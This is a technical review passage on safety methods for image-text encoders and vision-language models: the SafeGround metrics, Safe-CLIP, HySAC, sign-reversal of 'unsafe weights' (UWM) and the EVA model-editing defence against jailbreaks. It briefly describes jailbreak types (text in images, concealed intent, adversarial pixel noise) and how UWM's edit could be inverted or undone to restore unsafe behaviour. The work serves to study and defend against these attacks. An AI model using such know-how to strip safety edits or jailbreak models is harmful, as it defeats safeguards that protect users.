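|---|---|---|---|
| P(t_s), safe text | 73.1% | 50.1% | 50% |
| P(t_u), unsafe text | 5.2% | 19.0% | 50% |
| P(v_s), safe image | 87.4% | 81.5% | 50% |
| P(v_u), unsafe image | 7.6% | 34.1% | 50% |
| Txt | 6.4% | 27.9% | 25% |
| Img | 4.7% | 18.1% | 25% |
| PS | 67.5% | 45.9% | 33.3% |
| PU | 1.7% | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| GS | 1.2% | 6.4% | 8.3% |

Safe-CLIP improved on both kinds of unsafe query but got worse on both kinds of safe query. Given a harmless caption, it chose the harmless image no more often than the 50% expected by chance. D'Incà and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model lose useful knowledge. Their own training-free edit, Unsafe Weights Manipulation, left PS almost unchanged at 67.8%.

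The redirection loss offers a more direct explanation. If it worked perfectly, the unsafe image would get the same vector as the safe image, and the unsafe text the same vector as the safe text. All four similarities would then be equal, tiny errors would decide each comparison, and every preference would end up near 50%. Safe-CLIP's four preferences have all moved toward 50%, so the decline on safe queries may be partly what the training was designed to produce. Because redirection moves a violent picture close to its harmless partner, a search for a harmless scene could return the violent picture, an error that tests using only harmful queries cannot detect.

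The random column also shows that SafeGround does not fully separate safety from skill. An encoder that matched at random would beat Safe-CLIP on PU and GS, so a rise in either score is little evidence of improved safety unless the encoder maintains its classification accuracy.

Flaws in ViSU also make the scores less reliable. In the ShieldCLIP study, automatic classifiers labelled only 71% to 83% of ViSU's "unsafe" images and 78% to 85% of its "unsafe" captions as harmful, depending on the classifier. Some choices that count as failures are therefore probably harmless. In tuples like the one with the gun and the cake, the model also loses a point for not selecting a caption that does not fit the picture.

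### When correct recognition counts as unsafe

The main objection to these measures is that they penalise correct recognition, since SafeGround counts it as a failure when an encoder matches an unsafe image to its accurate caption. To get a GS of 1, the encoder must rate the accurate caption of a violent picture below the harmless caption, which does not describe the picture.

Content moderation depends on recognising unsafe content. A moderator may need to find every picture of a certain kind of abuse, or to flag an upload because it resembles a description of violence. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, argue that unlearning reduces a model's ability to tell safe content from unsafe content. They gave models harmful captions and only harmful images to choose from. CLIP ranked the correct image first for 73.1% of captions, and Safe-CLIP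 for 58.0%. When the models matched images to captions instead, the figures were 72.8% and 56.0%.

HySAC, an alternative to Safe-CLIP, keeps both safe and harmful content but places harmful items further from a central point. The operator can move a query inwards to find safe results or outwards to find harmful ones. HySAC ranked the correct harmful image first for 81.4% of harmful captions. With queries moved inwards, it ranked the paired safe image first for 30.5%, against Safe-CLIP's 8.0%. A model can therefore recognise harmful content and still steer searches away from it. HySAC's SafeGround scores would depend on which way the operator moved the queries.

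HySAC can also flag harmful images by their distance from the centre. On a mixed set of 442 images, it missed 6.8% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones, while a detector built on CLIP missed 22.1% and wrongly flagged 2.0%. HySAC is a retrained model with a different geometry, and according to Yousaf and colleagues, such models do not yet work with systems that take CLIP's vectors as input.

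The objection limits where SafeGround applies, but the measures still suit a public image search or recommendation system whose operator never wants to show harmful items, even to someone who asks for them. PS matters at least as much as PU there, because most users type harmless queries. For moderation, searching for evidence or filtering training data, a high PU is a defect, and the operator should measure how accurately the model recognises harmful content.

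SafeGround is also an indirect guide to image generation, because a generator uses only the text encoder and never chooses between two finished images. Safe-CLIP scored the safe image as more similar to the caption for only 19.0% of ViSU's harmful captions. Yet when Poppi and colleagues used its text encoder in Stable Diffusion, the share of harmful images produced from ViSU's harmful captions fell from 26.2% to 3.6%. SafeGround counts only which image scores higher, so a caption's embedding can move most of the way towards its safe partner and still fail. On I2P, a set of prompts written by real users, the share fell less, from 35.7% to 22.2%. Anyone who edits an encoder for a generator therefore needs to test the generated images directly, with prompts from outside the training data.

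## Finding unsafe weights in an image-text encoder and reversing their sign

Safe-CLIP's decline on harmless queries led D'Incà and colleagues to ask whether CLIP could be made safer without training. Their method, Unsafe Weights Manipulation (UWM), assumes that some weights serve unsafe content more than safe content. It runs safe and unsafe examples through the model, finds the weights that transmit relatively more signal for the unsafe ones, and multiplies those weights by −1. UWM made CLIP somewhat safer on harmful queries and kept it as safe as before on harmless ones, but most of the unsafe matching remained and classification accuracy fell by 11 points.

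### Scoring each weight

UWM adapts its score from pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. *Multiflow* (Farina, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) treats a layer as a set of inputs and a set of outputs, with one weight joining each input to each output. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's magnitude by the average signal its input sends and the average signal its output receives, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. D'Incà and colleagues use a similar score to find weights to change.

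Let θ_ij be the weight that joins input i to output j, and let ‖z_i‖ be the size of the activation at input i for one example. UWM computes:

E_i = mean of ‖z_i‖ × |θ_ij| over all outputs j

R_j = mean of ‖z_i‖ × |θ_ij| over all inputs i

φ_ij = E_i × R_j

E_i is the average signal that input i sends, and R_j is the average signal that output j receives. The absolute values stop positive and negative signals from cancelling.

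UWM then divides φ_ij by σ(z_i), the standard deviation of the activation at input i, because D'Incà and colleagues consider the estimate more reliable when the activation varies little. It averages the result over the safe examples and, separately, over the unsafe ones. The final score is the ratio of the two averages:

Φ_safe = mean of φ_ij / σ(z_i) over safe examples

Φ_unsafe = mean of φ_ij / σ(z_i) over unsafe examples

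Φ_ij = Φ_unsafe / Φ_safe

Suppose an input has size 1 on safe examples and size 2 on unsafe ones, so E_i doubles. The output receives an average signal of 0.5 on safe examples and 0.75 on unsafe ones, 1.5 times as much. If the input is equally variable on both, the ratio is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

An individual weight's magnitude has very little influence on this ratio. It enters only through averages over many weights, and the average in E_i is the same for safe and unsafe data, so it cancels. A weight close to zero can therefore get a high ratio because its input and output are both more active on unsafe data, even though reversing its sign would change almost nothing. The score from Farina and colleagues avoids this problem by including the weight's own magnitude. UWM restores that factor in the text encoder, where the final score is |θ_ij| × Φ_unsafe / Φ_safe. Including it in the image encoder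 severely damaged the model.

The calibration set contains 400 random tuples from ViSU's training data for each of 20 harm categories, or 8,000 in all. UWM scores the two encoders independently, using images for one and captions for the other. Drawing a different random calibration set changed the group score by only about 0.1 points. The method needs paired safe and unsafe examples but no gradient descent. Choosing which layers to edit, and how strongly, also involved trying many settings on a held-out validation set.

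### Selecting weights by their share of the total

UWM selects weights separately in each layer, using a threshold τ that D'Incà and colleagues set to 0.02. Their paper prints this condition for changing a weight:

Φ_ij / (sum of all scores in the layer) ≥ 1 − τ

Read literally, the condition requires one weight to hold at least 98% of the layer's total score. That would practically never happen in a matrix with hundreds of thousands of weights, so CLIP would stay unchanged. The rule described in the accompanying text instead selects the smallest group of weights that together hold at least a share τ of the total. Only this rule fits the results, since UWM changed CLIP considerably at τ = 0.02.

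The printed condition probably omits a running total. If the scores are sorted from lowest to highest and the numerator sums all scores up to and including the current one, the condition selects the same high-scoring group that the text describes.

Suppose a hypothetical layer has four weights with ratios of 1.1, 0.9, 3.0 and 1.0, and τ is 0.4. The ratios add up to 6.0. The third weight's ratio makes up 50% of that total, which exceeds the required 40%, so UWM selects only that weight. The printed condition would require a single weight's ratio to make up 60% of the total, so it would select none.

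The threshold τ is a share of the total score, not of the number of weights. Because the selected weights have the highest scores, they make up at most about 2% of each edited matrix when τ is 0.02. In CLIP ViT-L, the version of CLIP used in the main experiments, the attention output matrix in each layer of the text encoder is 768 by 768, so UWM changes at most about 11,800 of its 590,000 weights.

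### Why reversal is stronger than deletion

Pruning sets a selected weight to zero. UWM instead multiplies it by a factor α, which D'Incà and colleagues set to −1.

Suppose the third weight in the example is 0.5 and its input is 2 for an unsafe picture. The weight then contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the output. Deleting the weight reduces its contribution to 0, which changes the output by −1. Reversing its sign makes the contribution −1, which changes the output by −2. In general, multiplying the weight by α changes the output by (α − 1) × 0.5 × 2. Reversal therefore moves this layer's output in the same direction as deletion, but twice as far.

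The edit applies to safe inputs too. If the same input is 1 for a harmless picture, reversing the sign changes the output by −1, half as much as for the unsafe picture. UWM relies on such differences adding up across many weights. Unlike Safe-CLIP's redirection loss, UWM's formula sets no target for where the unsafe item ends up.

D'Incà and colleagues tested values of α from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As α rose towards 1, which leaves the weights unchanged, the model became better at matching harmless pictures to captions, and its safety scores fell towards their original levels. Safety was highest at −1, the end of the tested range, so stronger reversal might have raised it further, probably with a greater loss of ability.

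### Results on CLIP

The table compares UWM with unmodified CLIP and Safe-CLIP on SafeGround's scores for safe queries (PS), unsafe queries (PU) and all four queries together (GS). Accuracy is the average over 17 image classification tasks unrelated to safety.

| Measure | CLIP | UWM | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS, safe queries | 67.5% | 67.8% | 45.9% |
| PU, unsafe queries | 1.7% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
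| GS, all queries | 1.2% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Classification accuracy | 72.7% | 61.3% | 54.2% |

D'Incà and colleagues conclude that UWM offers the best trade-off between safety and preserved knowledge. The strongest evidence is on PS, where UWM avoids Safe-CLIP's 22-point drop. UWM also needs only about 5% as many tuples as ViSU's full training set contains.

The claim is weaker for unsafe queries. UWM gained 3.3 points of GS and lost 11.4 points of accuracy, or about 3.5 points of accuracy for each point of GS. Safe-CLIP gained 5.2 points of GS and lost 18.5 points of accuracy, or about 3.6 for each point. By this measure, the two methods trade accuracy for safety at nearly the same rate, and UWM changes both by less.

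Safety is also low in absolute terms. The edited model's GS of 4.5% means that it passed all four comparisons in about 225 of the roughly 5,000 tuples in ViSU's test set, compared with about 60 for CLIP and 320 for Safe-CLIP. A model that assigned similarities at random would pass in about 415. With UWM, at least one of the two unsafe queries still led to the unsafe item in 94.5% of tuples. An operator would still need a filter to keep harmful results from users, and editing also raised the model's classification error rate from 27.3% to 38.7%.

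Safe-CLIP is also no longer the only trained alternative. Yousaf and colleagues made SafeR-CLIP by training small low-rank additions to the weights of both encoders. It kept more accuracy than Safe-CLIP and was safer on ViSU. SafeR-CLIP and UWM can't be compared exactly because they were evaluated on different classification tests, but SafeR-CLIP's results suggest that methods that use training can also limit the loss of knowledge.

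### Testing the idea of unsafe weights

UWM shifted CLIP's preferences towards safe items, on top of any general damage it did. Damage alone could raise PU and GS, since a random model would score higher on both than the original, but the PS score makes this an unlikely explanation for the results. If the edit had only randomised the similarities in some of the tuples, it would have had to randomise about 46% of them to raise GS from 1.2% to 4.5%. PS would then have fallen to about 52%, but it stayed at 67.8%.

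It is harder to show that UWM did this by finding weights specific to unsafe content. D'Incà and colleagues compared three ways of scoring weights: the unsafe score alone, the unsafe score minus the safe score, and the ratio of the two. They tested each with and without UWM's adaptive rule for selecting a share of the total score. The table below also reports ordinary ability, measured as the share of harmless pictures for which the model ranks the correct harmless caption first.

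| Score | Adaptive rule | Correct harmless caption | PS | PU | GS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | – | 39.8% | 67.5% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Unsafe only | No | 24.3% | 60.9% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Unsafe only | Yes | 30.6% | 64.3% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Unsafe minus safe | No | 31.0% | 66.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Unsafe minus safe | Yes | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Unsafe / safe | No | 16.2% | 61.0% | 15.7% | 13.0% |
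| Unsafe / safe (UWM) | Yes | 32.0% | 67.8% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

Three of the edits left the model with similar ordinary ability, between 30.6% and 32.0%. Among these, UWM has the highest PS, PU and GS, though its advantage in GS is about one point. This suggests that comparing unsafe with safe activity helps to choose better weights than measuring unsafe activity alone, which also selects weights that matter for safe inputs.

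The ratio without the adaptive rule gave a GS of 13.0%, which is twice that of Safe-CLIP and well above the 8.3% expected from random similarities, so damage to the model alone cannot explain it. But the edited model found the correct harmless caption less than half as often as the original. By these measures, reversing weights can make CLIP considerably safer, but only by making it much less useful.

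The weight's magnitude contributes more to UWM's gain in GS than the ratio does. Without the magnitude factor in either encoder, GS rose only 0.7 points, to 1.9%, while PS reached 70.1% and the model still found the correct harmless caption for 38.0% of pictures. Adding the factor to the text encoder raised GS to 4.5%, a total gain of 3.3 points, but lowered the share of pictures matched to the correct harmless caption to 32.0%.

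Reversing a large weight has more effect than reversing a small one, which can explain this result. But multiplying by the weight's size also changes which weights UWM selects. A weight of 0.5 with a ratio of 3.0 scores 1.5, while a weight of 2 with a ratio of 1.1 scores 2.2. UWM would select the second weight first, although its input and output are only slightly more active on unsafe data than on safe data.

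### Differences between encoders and layers

Almost all of the safety gain comes from the text encoder. The next table shows what happened when the researchers edited each encoder alone.

| Edited encoder | Correct harmless caption | PS | PU | GS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39.8% | 67.5% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Text only | 32.5% | 66.3% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Image only | 39.4% | 68.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
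| Both | 32.0% | 67.8% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

Editing the image encoder alone did almost no damage and slightly lowered GS. The image encoder may still contain unsafe associations. The image score leaves out each weight's magnitude, so UWM may have reversed many weights that were too small to matter. Including magnitude reduced the share of correct captions to zero. The method therefore found either image weights with very little effect or weights that the whole encoder depended on, and none in between that were useful to edit.

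The choice of layer matters just as much. D'Incà and colleagues tried four matrices in each encoder (the two MLP matrices and the attention value and output matrices), in all 16 combinations. Whenever they edited either MLP matrix in the text encoder, the model found the correct harmless caption for at most 3.1% of pictures. Editing the first MLP matrix in the image encoder reduced this to zero, whatever they edited in the text encoder.

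Reversing the selected weights in the text encoder's MLP harmed the matching of harmless images and captions, so the score had evidently picked out weights that were essential for ordinary captions, not just ones that mattered for unsafe content. The final version of UWM edits the text encoder's attention output matrices and the image encoder's second MLP matrices. The researchers chose these matrices by testing the results of each edit, so a developer cannot decide where to edit from the score alone.

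Editing the text encoder's value matrices together with the image encoder's second MLP matrix made the model choose the safe caption for both pictures in 29.3% of tuples, compared with 19.1% for UWM. But the model chose the safe picture for both captions in only 5.0% of tuples, compared with 10.9% for UWM, and PS fell to 56.3%. An evaluation that used only pictures as queries would therefore have favoured this edit over UWM, even though it was worse overall.

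D'Incà and colleagues also varied τ from 0.0005 to 0.03. As UWM changed more weights, safety rose steadily and ordinary ability fell. They interpret the steady rise as evidence that UWM finds weights associated with unsafe concepts. However, the trend fits better with unsafe associations being spread across many weights that also support ordinary ability. If a small group of weights were responsible for unsafe matching, the gain should have levelled off once UWM had reversed that group.

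The supplementary ablations do not include a control that reverses the sign of the same number of randomly chosen weights, with similar magnitudes and in the same matrices. Without it, the size of UWM's advantage over an arbitrary disturbance of those matrices is unknown. The existing evidence supports the claim that some weights are more involved in unsafe content than others, but goes against the stronger claim that some weights are unsafe in themselves.

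### Comparison with gradient-based pruning

D'Incà and colleagues knew of no other training-free method for this task, so they built two for comparison. Both use gradients to find weights and then set those weights to zero. The first, G-Unsafe, uses a loss that would make the model less safe if training reduced it. For the text encoder, the loss is the average over the calibration set of:

D(T(t_s), T₀(t_u)) − D(T(t_s), V₀(v_s))

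Here D is the cosine distance, which is smaller for more similar vectors, T is the text encoder under examination, and T₀ and V₀ are frozen copies of the text and image encoders. Reducing the loss would move a safe caption t_s towards its unsafe version t_u and away from its own picture v_s. G-Unsafe calculates how sensitive the loss is to each weight and deletes the weights to which it is most sensitive, without ever updating the encoder to reduce the loss. The second method, G-Safe-CLIP, does the same with a reversed version of Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss.

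A basic weakness of this approach is that a gradient's magnitude shows how sensitive the loss is to a small change in a weight, but not whether deleting the weight would raise or lower the loss. Some of the deleted weights may have been helping the model prefer safe items. This may be why gradient-based pruning mainly made CLIP worse at matching in the retrieval tests on ViSU.

UWM outperforms these two gradient methods, but this is only weak evidence for its scoring formula in particular. The methods also differ in what they do to the weights they choose, since UWM reverses their sign and the gradient methods delete them.

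### Other encoders and LLaVA

D'Incà and colleagues report that UWM also improved the safety of SigLIP, an encoder that learns from each image-text pair separately, and CoCa, which learns to write captions as well as match them to images. The same values of τ and α worked well across models, but the best layers to edit depended on the architecture and the original training. A developer with a new encoder would therefore have to search again for suitable layers, and editing some of the candidates could destroy the model.

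D'Incà and colleagues also ran the LLaVA captioning test with Safe-CLIP's image encoder, with and without UWM.

| Vision encoder | Captions judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 31.7% |
| CLIP with UWM | 21.9% |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.0% |
| Safe-CLIP with UWM | 3.5% |

UWM removed about a third of the unsafe captions, while Safe-CLIP removed three quarters, so Safe-CLIP is the better of the two if the only aim is to prevent unsafe captions. Combining them worked best, so UWM can add to safety fine-tuning as well as replace it.

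The improvement from UWM is surprising because LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder, and editing that encoder alone did not raise GS. The edit may weaken the signal of violence in a picture without changing the rankings that determine GS, and LLaVA may then leave the violence out of its caption. The difference may also arise because LLaVA uses the patch vectors, while GS depends on a single vector for the whole picture. A lower share of unsafe captions could also mean that LLaVA has become worse at recognising what is in pictures generally, but the image edit had little effect on how well CLIP matches harmless pictures and text, so a severe loss is less likely.

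### Limits and misuse

D'Incà and colleagues show examples in which the edited CLIP still returns the same harmful item as the original, and some in which Safe-CLIP fails too. They attribute these failures to CLIP's strong original preference for unsafe matches.

The researchers also acknowledge that someone could use UWM to make a model less safe by targeting the weights most involved in safe content. They argue that this would require significant changes to the method, such as a new scoring function. But an attacker's first attempt would need only a small change, because swapping the ratio's numerator and denominator ranks weights by their relative activity on safe content. It is not known whether reversing the sign of those weights would make CLIP more harmful or just less capable.

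A more direct problem for a released model is that sign reversal can be undone. Multiplying the same weights by −1 again restores their original values exactly, whereas deletion would have erased them. Someone who has only the edited model may be able to find these weights, because UWM's score uses absolute values, which reversal does not change. Running the published procedure on similar calibration data should therefore select many of the same weights. D'Incà and colleagues did not test this recovery or the effect of further fine-tuning.

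## Rewriting the response that harmful inputs trigger

Direct model editing lets the editor choose a layer's new output, whereas reversing a weight's sign only moves the output away from its old value. The editor records the vector that a harmful input produces inside a layer, decides what the layer should return for that vector, and solves for weights that produce that output. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues used this idea in EVA to make generative VLMs refuse jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safety training. EVA stopped nearly all the attacks in their standard tests and only slightly reduced general ability, but the result depends heavily on editing the right image token.

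### From correcting facts to refusing requests

The technique comes from attempts to correct facts in text-only models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and measured the probability of the right completion. They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. With the noise in place, they restored one internal activation at a time. Restoring a single MLP output at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring an attention output there recovered 1.6.

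Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers work like a lookup table, in which the vector k that enters the down-projection W_down is a key and the output v is the value stored under it. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), can make a model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris. It finds the key for "Space Needle" and a value that leads to the answer "Paris", then changes W_down so that the key returns exactly that value, with as little error as possible on other keys.

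ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands together. After 10,000 edits, the model GPT-J gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases with MEMIT and 21.0% with repeated use of ROME. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) attributes the difference to how strictly each method constrains the edit. ROME requires the new key to return its value exactly, while MEMIT only keeps the squared error small, which lets one formula handle a whole batch.

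*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng et al., 2025) applied MEMIT's formula to safety by attaching refusals to harmful words in text-only models. On Vicuna-7B, it cut average ASR from 82.1% to 6.7% and barely changed the score on the conversation test MT-Bench (6.77 before, 6.84 after). On Llama-2-7B, it cut ASR from 23.2% to 0.1% but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 6.31. EVA extends this method to images.

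### Finding the harmful keys

EVA uses 200 requests from the HarmBench collection as calibration examples. Each comes with a generated picture of its subject, joined to a picture of the harmful words as text.

Suppose the request is "How do I hack an account?" A separate language model, GPT-4o, picks out "hack" as the harmful word and writes several sentences that contain it. EVA runs these sentences through the VLM, records the key at the word "hack" in the chosen layer for each one, and averages the keys. A word's key depends partly on the words before it, so averaging keeps what the keys have in common across contexts.

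A picture has no list of words to choose from and may produce hundreds of visual tokens, so EVA uses the model's attention weights to select one. For each sentence, it measures the attention from "hack" to every image token, then averages these weights across the sentences. The token with the highest average supplies the visual key.

The choice of words affects general ability as well as safety. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct instead of GPT-4o to choose the words, the two models agreed on 92.3% of them, and the edited Llama-2-7B scored 6.12 on MT-Bench, close to the 6.31 it scored with GPT-4o's words. When Llama-2-7B chose the words itself, agreement fell to 54.5% and the score to 5.39. ASR under one text attack stayed below 2% in all three cases, so a safety test alone would not have revealed the poor word list.

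### Finding a value that produces refusal

EVA next needs a value v for each key. It keeps the weights frozen, replaces the layer's output at the harmful token with a trial vector, and improves that vector by gradient descent. The quantity to minimise is:

−log P_v(refusal | I, q) + λ KL(P_v(· | u) ‖ P(· | u))

I is the picture, q is the harmful request and u is a harmless input. P gives the original model's probabilities, and P_v gives them with the trial vector in place. The first term is small when the model is likely to answer "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term is therefore small when answers to harmless inputs change little. The number λ balances the two terms. In the text-only predecessor, u was a question of the form "What is a bomb?", λ was 0.0625 and the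 search took 25 steps.

The layer returns much the same value for "hack" whether the user asks for help with a crime or asks about computer history. Later layers must therefore use the rest of the sentence to determine whether the model refuses, and the second term favours values that let them do so.

The target sentence is the same for every request. Wang and colleagues also tried refusals that were written for each request and gave reasons. On InternVL3.5-8B, the average attack success rate (ASR) on the benchmark MM-SafetyBench fell from 36.7% to 16.3% with specific refusals and to 4.0% with the single sentence, and general ability hardly differed. They suggest that a small edit can enforce one response more reliably than many. With the single sentence, however, the user gets no explanation of what was wrong with the request.

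### Solving for the new weights

With keys and values in hand, EVA computes the new down-projection in one step:

W' = W + R K^T (C + K K^T)^-1

- W is the original down-projection matrix and W' is its replacement.
- K holds the harmful keys, one per column, for both words and image tokens.
- R = V − W K, where V holds the target values in matching columns. R is the gap between what the layer should return and what it returns now.
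- C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. If K₀ holds those keys as columns, C = K₀ K₀^T.
- ^T turns a matrix's rows into columns, and ^-1 is the matrix inverse.

Nobody has the full list of keys from a model's training, so MEMIT estimates C from a sample of text. It averages k k^T over the sample and multiplies by a factor, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight old behaviour gets relative to new. EVA takes its sample from Wikipedia.

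The formula minimises the sum of two penalties on the weight change Δ = W' − W. The first, ‖Δ K₀‖², is the squared change in output for ordinary keys. The second, ‖Δ K − R‖², is the squared distance from the targets for harmful keys. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives Δ C + (Δ K − R) K^T = 0, which rearranges to Δ = R K^T (C + K K^T)^-1.

### How much of the target an edit reaches

Because the formula balances two penalties, the harmful key moves only part of the way to its target. With a single key k, the edit covers this fraction of the gap:

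s / (1 + s), where s = k^T C^-1 k

In the simplest case, C is diagonal and k is a unit vector along one axis. Then s is 1 divided by C's entry for that axis, and the entry is large if ordinary text often activates that channel strongly.

| Entry in C | s | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% |

The edit is therefore weaker along directions that the model uses more often. This protects ordinary abilities, but a harmful word whose key resembles those of everyday text will keep most of its old value. ROME's exact constraint would force the whole change in all three cases, regardless of the damage to other inputs.

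Keys that point the same way reinforce one another. If n harmful words share one key and one target, the fraction of the gap covered becomes ns / (1 + ns). With an entry of 9, a single word covers 10% of the gap, but a hundred such words cover 92%. The effect is smaller in practice because real keys overlap only partly. Even so, a long list of similar words can override the protection that C gives to a common direction.

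The edit changes the response to harmless inputs to the extent that their keys resemble harmful ones. In the diagonal example, a harmless key with a component of 0.5 along the edited axis receives half the change that the harmful key does, and a key with no component along that axis is unaffected.

### Spreading the change over layers

EVA follows MEMIT in dividing the change among several neighbouring layers, since smaller changes to each matrix tend to be more robust. If L is the highest edited layer, layer l aims for this part of the gap:

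R_l = (V − W_L K) / (L − l + 1)

For Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, the text-only method edits layers 7 and 8. It divides the gap by 2 at layer 7 and by 1 at layer 8. MEMIT runs the model again after changing each layer, so the last update covers only the remaining gap, and each layer closes about the same share of the original gap. Wang and colleagues use the same divisors and describe the result as smaller updates in lower layers.

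They chose which layers to edit based on earlier work on editing facts, then checked that choice by editing VLMs at different depths. The best balance of safety and ability came at layer 8 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layer 9 of 36 in InternVL3.5-8B. These are also the best layers in the text-only models that the VLMs are built on. Both are earlier than the middle layers where Fu and colleagues found the largest effect on attack success rate. An early edit may work well because it leaves many later layers to turn the altered value into a refusal. The check used MM-SafetyBench and MM-Vet-v2, and some of the final results come from the same benchmarks, so those scores are not a fully independent check.

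### Results on three models

Wang and colleagues tested each VLM in eighteen attack settings. Twelve combine four collections of harmful requests with three attacks: FigStep writes the request inside a picture, Hades conceals the harmful intent in the scene, and ADV-16 adds optimised noise to the pixels. The other six come from two benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench and MultiTrust. The table gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) over all eighteen settings, the ASR on the MM-SafetyBench set that combines a generated picture with written words, and three general-ability scores. "EVA, text only" edits word keys but no image tokens.

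| Model | Safeguard | Mean ASR | Combined set | MM-Vet-v2 | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 46.0% | 37% | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.5 |
| | VLGuard | 2.1% | 14% | 28.1 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| | EVA, text only | 9.3% | 33% | 28.6 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| | EVA | 1.7% | 13% | 28.3 | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 22.8% | 51% | 56.9 | 49.9 | 60.1 |
| | VLGuard | 2.5% | 11% | 46.6 | 50.2 | 61.6 |
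| | EVA, text only | 4.1% | 22% | 55.7 | 49.6 | 61.1 |
| | EVA | 0.1% | 0% | 55.5 | 48.2 | 60.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | None | 17.9% | 48% | 69.1 | 57.6 | 68.3 |
| | VLGuard | 1.8% | 11% | 67.5 | 57.1 | 67.0 |
| | EVA, text only | 3.8% | 9% | 69.0 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| | EVA | 0.9% | 3% | 69.3 | 57.6 | 67.5 |

EVA has the lowest mean ASR on all three models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it reduced ASR on the combined set to zero, while scores fell by 1.4 points on MM-Vet-v2 and 1.7 on MMMU. Its weakest results are on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where 13% of attacks in the combined set still succeeded.

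Parts of this evaluation favour EVA. Three of the eighteen settings use HarmBench, which also supplied the requests for the edit. The pictures in the combined set closely resemble the calibration pictures, since both join a generated image to written words. The pixel noise in ADV-16 came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, so for the other two models it tests only whether an attack from LLaVA transfers to them. Attacks rebuilt against the edited LLaVA succeed more often than the originals.

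### How close fine-tuning comes

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, the safety training set used as the fine-tuning baseline. It has 977 harmful images, each with one instruction, and 1,023 safe images, each with one harmless and one harmful instruction, for a total of about 3,000 image-instruction pairs. GPT-4 wrote the target answers. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs and 5,000 ordinary examples took less than an hour on two graphics processors. Afterwards, the model answered 0.9% of harmful instructions about safe images, down from 87.5%.

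In the tests by Wang and colleagues, VLGuard and EVA tied in 28 of the 54 combinations of model and attack. EVA had the lower attack success rate in 20 and VLGuard in 6, usually by only one percentage point. EVA's clearest safety advantage is on attacks that put text in images. On the combined set, 11% of attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL-7B with VLGuard and none did with EVA.

The comparison between EVA and fine-tuning is mixed on general ability. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuning lowered the MM-Vet-v2 score by 10.3 points but slightly raised the MMMU and MMStar scores, where it also beat EVA. MM-Vet-v2 requires free-form answers, so fine-tuning may have changed how the model writes more than its ability to solve problems.

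The ordinary examples in the training mix also affect how often the model answers harmless questions. Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in the XSTest set before fine-tuning, 41.6% after fine-tuning on VLGuard alone, and 80.8% with the 5,000 ordinary examples added. Wang and colleagues report 2,977 training examples for VLGuard, which matches the number of safety pairs alone. If they left out the ordinary examples, their comparison would understate what fine-tuning can preserve.

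### Why the image token matters

One ablation of EVA replaced the attention rule with other ways of choosing the image token. Wang and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured safety on images from MM-SafetyBench.

| Image token edited | ASR | MM-Vet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51% | 56.9 |
| Random | 0% | 10.4 |
| Always the first | 0% | 12.1 |
| Nearest to the word's key by distance | 8% | 54.4 |
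| Nearest to the word's key by angle | 5% | 55.2 |
| Largest gradient | 2% | 56.0 |
| Highest attention | 0% | 55.5 |

Choosing a token at random gives the same perfect ASR as choosing it by attention, but it ruins the model. A random patch will often show sky, wall or floor, so its key probably resembles keys from many harmless photographs. The edit would then attach a refusal to something found in almost every picture. The damage from the three-token edit of InternVL3.5-8B probably has a similar cause. Even two tokens chosen by attention lowered that model's MM-Vet-v2 score to 45.4.

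The matrix C should prevent this by weakening edits along common directions, but EVA estimates C from Wikipedia, which has no image tokens. A direction that is common in pictures but rare in text therefore has a small entry in C, and the formula makes nearly the full change along it. This would explain why word edits tolerate mistakes better than image edits. Adding keys from ordinary photographs to C might make the choice of token less critical.

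The gradient rule preserved slightly more ability than attention did, but reading attention weights requires no extra computation because the model already computes them whenever it runs.

### What the image edit adds

In each of the three models, the text-only edit accounts for just over four fifths of EVA's total reduction in mean ASR. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that text safety neurons also contribute to refusing harmful pictures. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the text-only edit cut ASR in MultiTrust's cross-modal group from 88% to zero.

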